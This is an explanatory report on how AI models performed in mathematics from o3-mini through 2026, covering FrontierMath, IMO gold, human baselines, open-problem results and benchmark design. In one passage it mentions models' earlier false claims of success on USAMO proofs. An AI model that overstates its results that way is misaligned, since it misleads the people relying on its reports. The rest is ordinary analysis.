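The day after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, Matolcsi asked Glazer what he thought. Glazer said he was shocked and expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and win an easy gold medal. This was a natural expectation, since a model that could solve a quarter of FrontierMath ought to manage problems for school pupils.

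o3-mini (high) soon gave reason for doubt. It had scored 32% in OpenAI's test with Python, but Matolcsi wrote in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that, as far as he knew, it couldn't solve a single IMO problem from recent years. On problems from KöMaL, a monthly Hungarian contest for school pupils, he thought it did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader. One KöMaL problem that it never solved for him is about a grasshopper that jumps around on the positive integers and lands on each exactly once. Can the lengths of its jumps also include every positive integer exactly once?

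The grasshopper can visit every number and use every jump length without repeating any. Suppose it is at a, the smallest number it hasn't visited is m, and the smallest length it hasn't used is d. If m = a + d, a single jump reaches m and uses d. Otherwise it jumps to some huge number N, then to N + d, then back to m. If N is large enough, both long jumps have new lengths, and the two lengths differ because m isn't a + d. Repeating this eventually covers every number and every length. Four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader solved the problem, and a FrontierMath contributor who commented on Matolcsi's post called it easy and very standard. o3-mini consistently got even the final answer wrong.

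Matolcsi concluded that he and Glazer had changed their minds too much because of one number. He suspected that problems with numerical answers mostly test a different skill. On the AIME, where every answer is a whole number, he finds that the main idea is almost always obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and that the hard part is calculating correctly in the time allowed. He also couldn't tell whether the next model, if its FrontierMath score rose to 60%, would have advanced by one school year in writing proofs or reached the level of a researcher.

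In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved the same five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold. AI thus won gold within seven months of Glazer's forecast, but with newer models than o3. Publicly available models did much worse. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, found that the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully solved only one problem in four tries. For each try, the model wrote 32 solutions and picked the best in a knockout tournament it judged itself.

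Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that even the gold medals taught little, mainly because, by bad luck, five of the six problems were too easy to reveal a new ability and the other was too hard. The five that the models solved rate between 5 and 25 on Evan Chen's difficulty scale. In May, Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40 from the 2024 IMO. The sixth problem, rated 50, asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025-by-2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The obvious guess is 4,048, but the answer is 2,112, which no language model found.

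The essay credits the models with a gain in reliability. With only one submission per problem, each wrote five proofs without a logical gap, a clear change from the false claims of success in the USAMO test. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model knew it didn't have the answer to the sixth IMO problem.

After the USAMO in March, the essay's author wrote that models such as o3-mini had much of what they needed to solve the problems, including the one rated 30, and probably required only minor improvements. Deep Think solved that problem two months later. In this case, studying the failed attempts gave a better forecast than either o3-mini's high FrontierMath score or its dismal olympiad score.

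### Human scores

FrontierMath scores are easier to interpret alongside human results. In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at MIT for about forty mathematicians and exceptional undergraduates. They worked in eight teams and had four and a half hours for 23 FrontierMath problems. They could search the internet and write code, but couldn't consult an AI. The average team solved 4.4 problems, or 19%, and team scores mostly ranged from 13% to 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, the successor to o3-mini, solved five problems, or 22%, at medium effort.

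Most teams were about half undergraduates and half experts, meaning people who had or were studying for a graduate degree in one of the subjects. Sixteen of the problems were advanced ones in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory, and no team had an expert in all four. To allow for this, Epoch also counted the problems that at least one team had solved, which raised the human score to about 35%. But counting this way can give people up to eight tries at a problem, while o4-mini had one.

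The competition was also harder than the full benchmark. Tier 3 problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the benchmark, so Epoch calculated what the scores would be with the benchmark's mix of tiers.

| How the score is counted | Human teams | o4-mini, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Average team, competition problems | 19% | 22% |
| Solved by any team, competition problems | about 35% | 22% |
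| Average team, reweighted by tier | about 30% | about 37% |
| Solved by any team, reweighted by tier | 52% | about 37% |

The reweighted scores aren't very reliable. Only three of the competition's problems were in Tier 2, and they determine 40% of a reweighted score, so one more correct answer among them adds 13 points. o4-mini scored 19% on the full benchmark, about half its reweighted score. Epoch nevertheless settled on a human baseline of 30% to 50%, and expected models to pass it clearly by the end of 2025. People might also have done much better with more time. o4-mini needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while the participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

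### Solving a problem once

By October 2025 the best score in a single run on Tiers 1 to 3 was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57%, had been solved by at least one model in at least one run. Someone who asks one model once should expect the lower figure, but the higher one is more useful for forecasting, because if a model sometimes solves a problem, a later model is likely to solve it regularly.

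Part of the count came from 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5. On average, one run solved 29% of the problems, two runs together solved 35%, four solved 39%, and all 32 solved 46%. Each doubling added less than the one before, so Epoch guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50% and that all the models together would stay below 70%. To check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and none of the tries succeeded.

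That doesn't prove those ten were out of reach, as Epoch acknowledged. If a solution takes k steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of solving the problem in one try is

$$P = p^k.$$

With ten steps and p = 0.5, the model succeeds on average once in 1,024 tries. Even if all ten problems were like this, there would be a 38% chance of seeing no success in 1,000 tries. But a fairly modest improvement in p would greatly raise the success rate on such a problem, to 35% at p = 0.9 and 90% at p = 0.99.

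The estimated ceiling was also too low because of errors in the benchmark. Epoch had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which it considered conservative. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five, together 43% of the problems in those tiers. Some of the problems that no model was credited with solving in 2025 probably had incorrect reference answers.

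Scores on the hardest problems rose fastest. In the autumn of 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in one run and 17% over two. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the company's new flagship model had scored 98% on the revised Tier 4. Later that month, QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. The revision can't account for much of the rise, because it changed or removed only 19 of the 50 problems.

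OpenAI's access to the benchmark can't explain Astra's score either. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, and Epoch held back the other 20. Epoch later removed seven problems from the tier, so at least 13 of the held-back problems remain. Astra's score of 98% on the 41 private problems now in Tier 4 means it solved 40 of them, including at least 12 that Epoch had kept from OpenAI.

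Even a near-perfect score in mathematics is weak evidence of how well a model does other work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's combined index of mathematics benchmarks but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

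### Open problems in 2026

In 2025, o3-mini's guesswork and lack of originality could easily seem like lasting weaknesses of AI. As late as January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed with Epoch AI why AI's mathematical abilities could remain strong in some places and weak in others for a long time.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%, and that 42% have a complete, computer-checked proof in Lean. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from one prompt to one AI agent, according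 to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single exception. A machine can sometimes find one just by trying many candidates. Most of the release consists of general proofs, which are harder to find that way.

One of these concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis (RH) says that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians knew that the real parts lay between 0 and 1 but could exclude only a sliver at each edge of that range, and the slivers narrowed higher up. OpenAI's model proved that no real part exceeds 7/8. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called this a result "that no one ever imagined would be proved without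 also getting RH". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, considers AI superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. Within a few months, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens. A few years earlier, people were mocking the best models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. djbinder sees no precedent in the history of science. The closest comparison may be what professional Go players went through after the program AlphaGo, but they can go on competing with each other however strong the machines become. In mathematics, a theorem stays proved once someone or something has proved it.

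*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but keep quiet about failures, costs and human help. This time OpenAI did say that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which means the model made progress on roughly 9% of them.

Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark consists of 68 conjectures posed or studied by Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, which Bloom chose as especially hard and interesting. A model has $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and four other models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra reached five, at a total cost of over $220,000. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in OpenAI's release, according to Epoch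 AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

### New abilities, or the old ones made stronger

Models no longer depend on lucky guesses. A Lean proof can't contain an unproved conjecture, and models now also do well when experts grade their written arguments. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade answers to ten problems whose solutions were at most 12 pages long. GPT-6 Astra got seven right, and ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on Astra, got nine. But the experts thought that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and that the exposition was generally weak, even in the best system. Readers of o3-mini's wordy traces had a similar complaint, so this weakness has persisted longer than the others.

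It is harder to say whether the models have become original. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a favourite trick of his from ergodic theory in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, could not be farther apart. The trick replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat from close up, such as the surface of a ball) with an object that is divided into layers and studied with measure theory, the general theory of size and probability. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, likewise writes of "clever new ideas" in the papers, and expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with those ideas once they understand them. On this view, the models can now come up with original ideas, which o3-mini couldn't.

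The same example also supports a less dramatic explanation, that the models have the same kind of knowledge as o3-mini but search it far better. Sauer had devised and published the trick. The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Deep Think's results had already suggested that broad knowledge can substitute for originality. The ten-step calculation shows how a model could go from almost never solving a problem to nearly always solving it just by making fewer mistakes at each step.

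The second account probably explains much of the progress, but it doesn't vindicate the forecast that the weaknesses would last. Using a known technique on a problem where nobody had thought to use it is what the mathematicians said o3-mini could not do. Sauer himself cites the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If that counts as creativity in people, it is hard to see why it shouldn't in a model. The 2026 results don't test the ability to find good questions, because OpenAI's model started from problems that people had already posed. Nicholas Williams, another of the mathematicians who responded, pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures would be good ones.

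### Benchmarks that remain informative

In May 2026, before the autumn's results, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* argued that the usual design for a reasoning benchmark was obsolete. That design uses text-only problems that are easy to grade and that human experts can solve within hours, and FrontierMath follows it fairly closely. Epoch thought that new benchmarks would have to give up at least one of text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or the assumption that experts do better than AI.

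The easiest change is to add pictures. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models a photo of them and the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%. For longer tasks, Epoch suggests large software projects or a series of card games in which the player has to improve from one game to the next.

Evaluations that are hard to grade require paying experts to read the AI's work, as the o3-mini study did. Epoch suggests using judges who already evaluate people's work. In 2025, the official IMO markers graded the AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' work, and journals or essay competitions could do something similar.

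Unsolved problems can't be too easy for experts, and they are still easy to grade if a program can check the answer. But a proof can be much longer in a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's disproof of one Erdős conjecture, on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model that has to write its proof in Lean may therefore fail on a problem it could have solved on paper. Once someone publishes a solution to an open problem, later models may have been trained on it, so Epoch plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.
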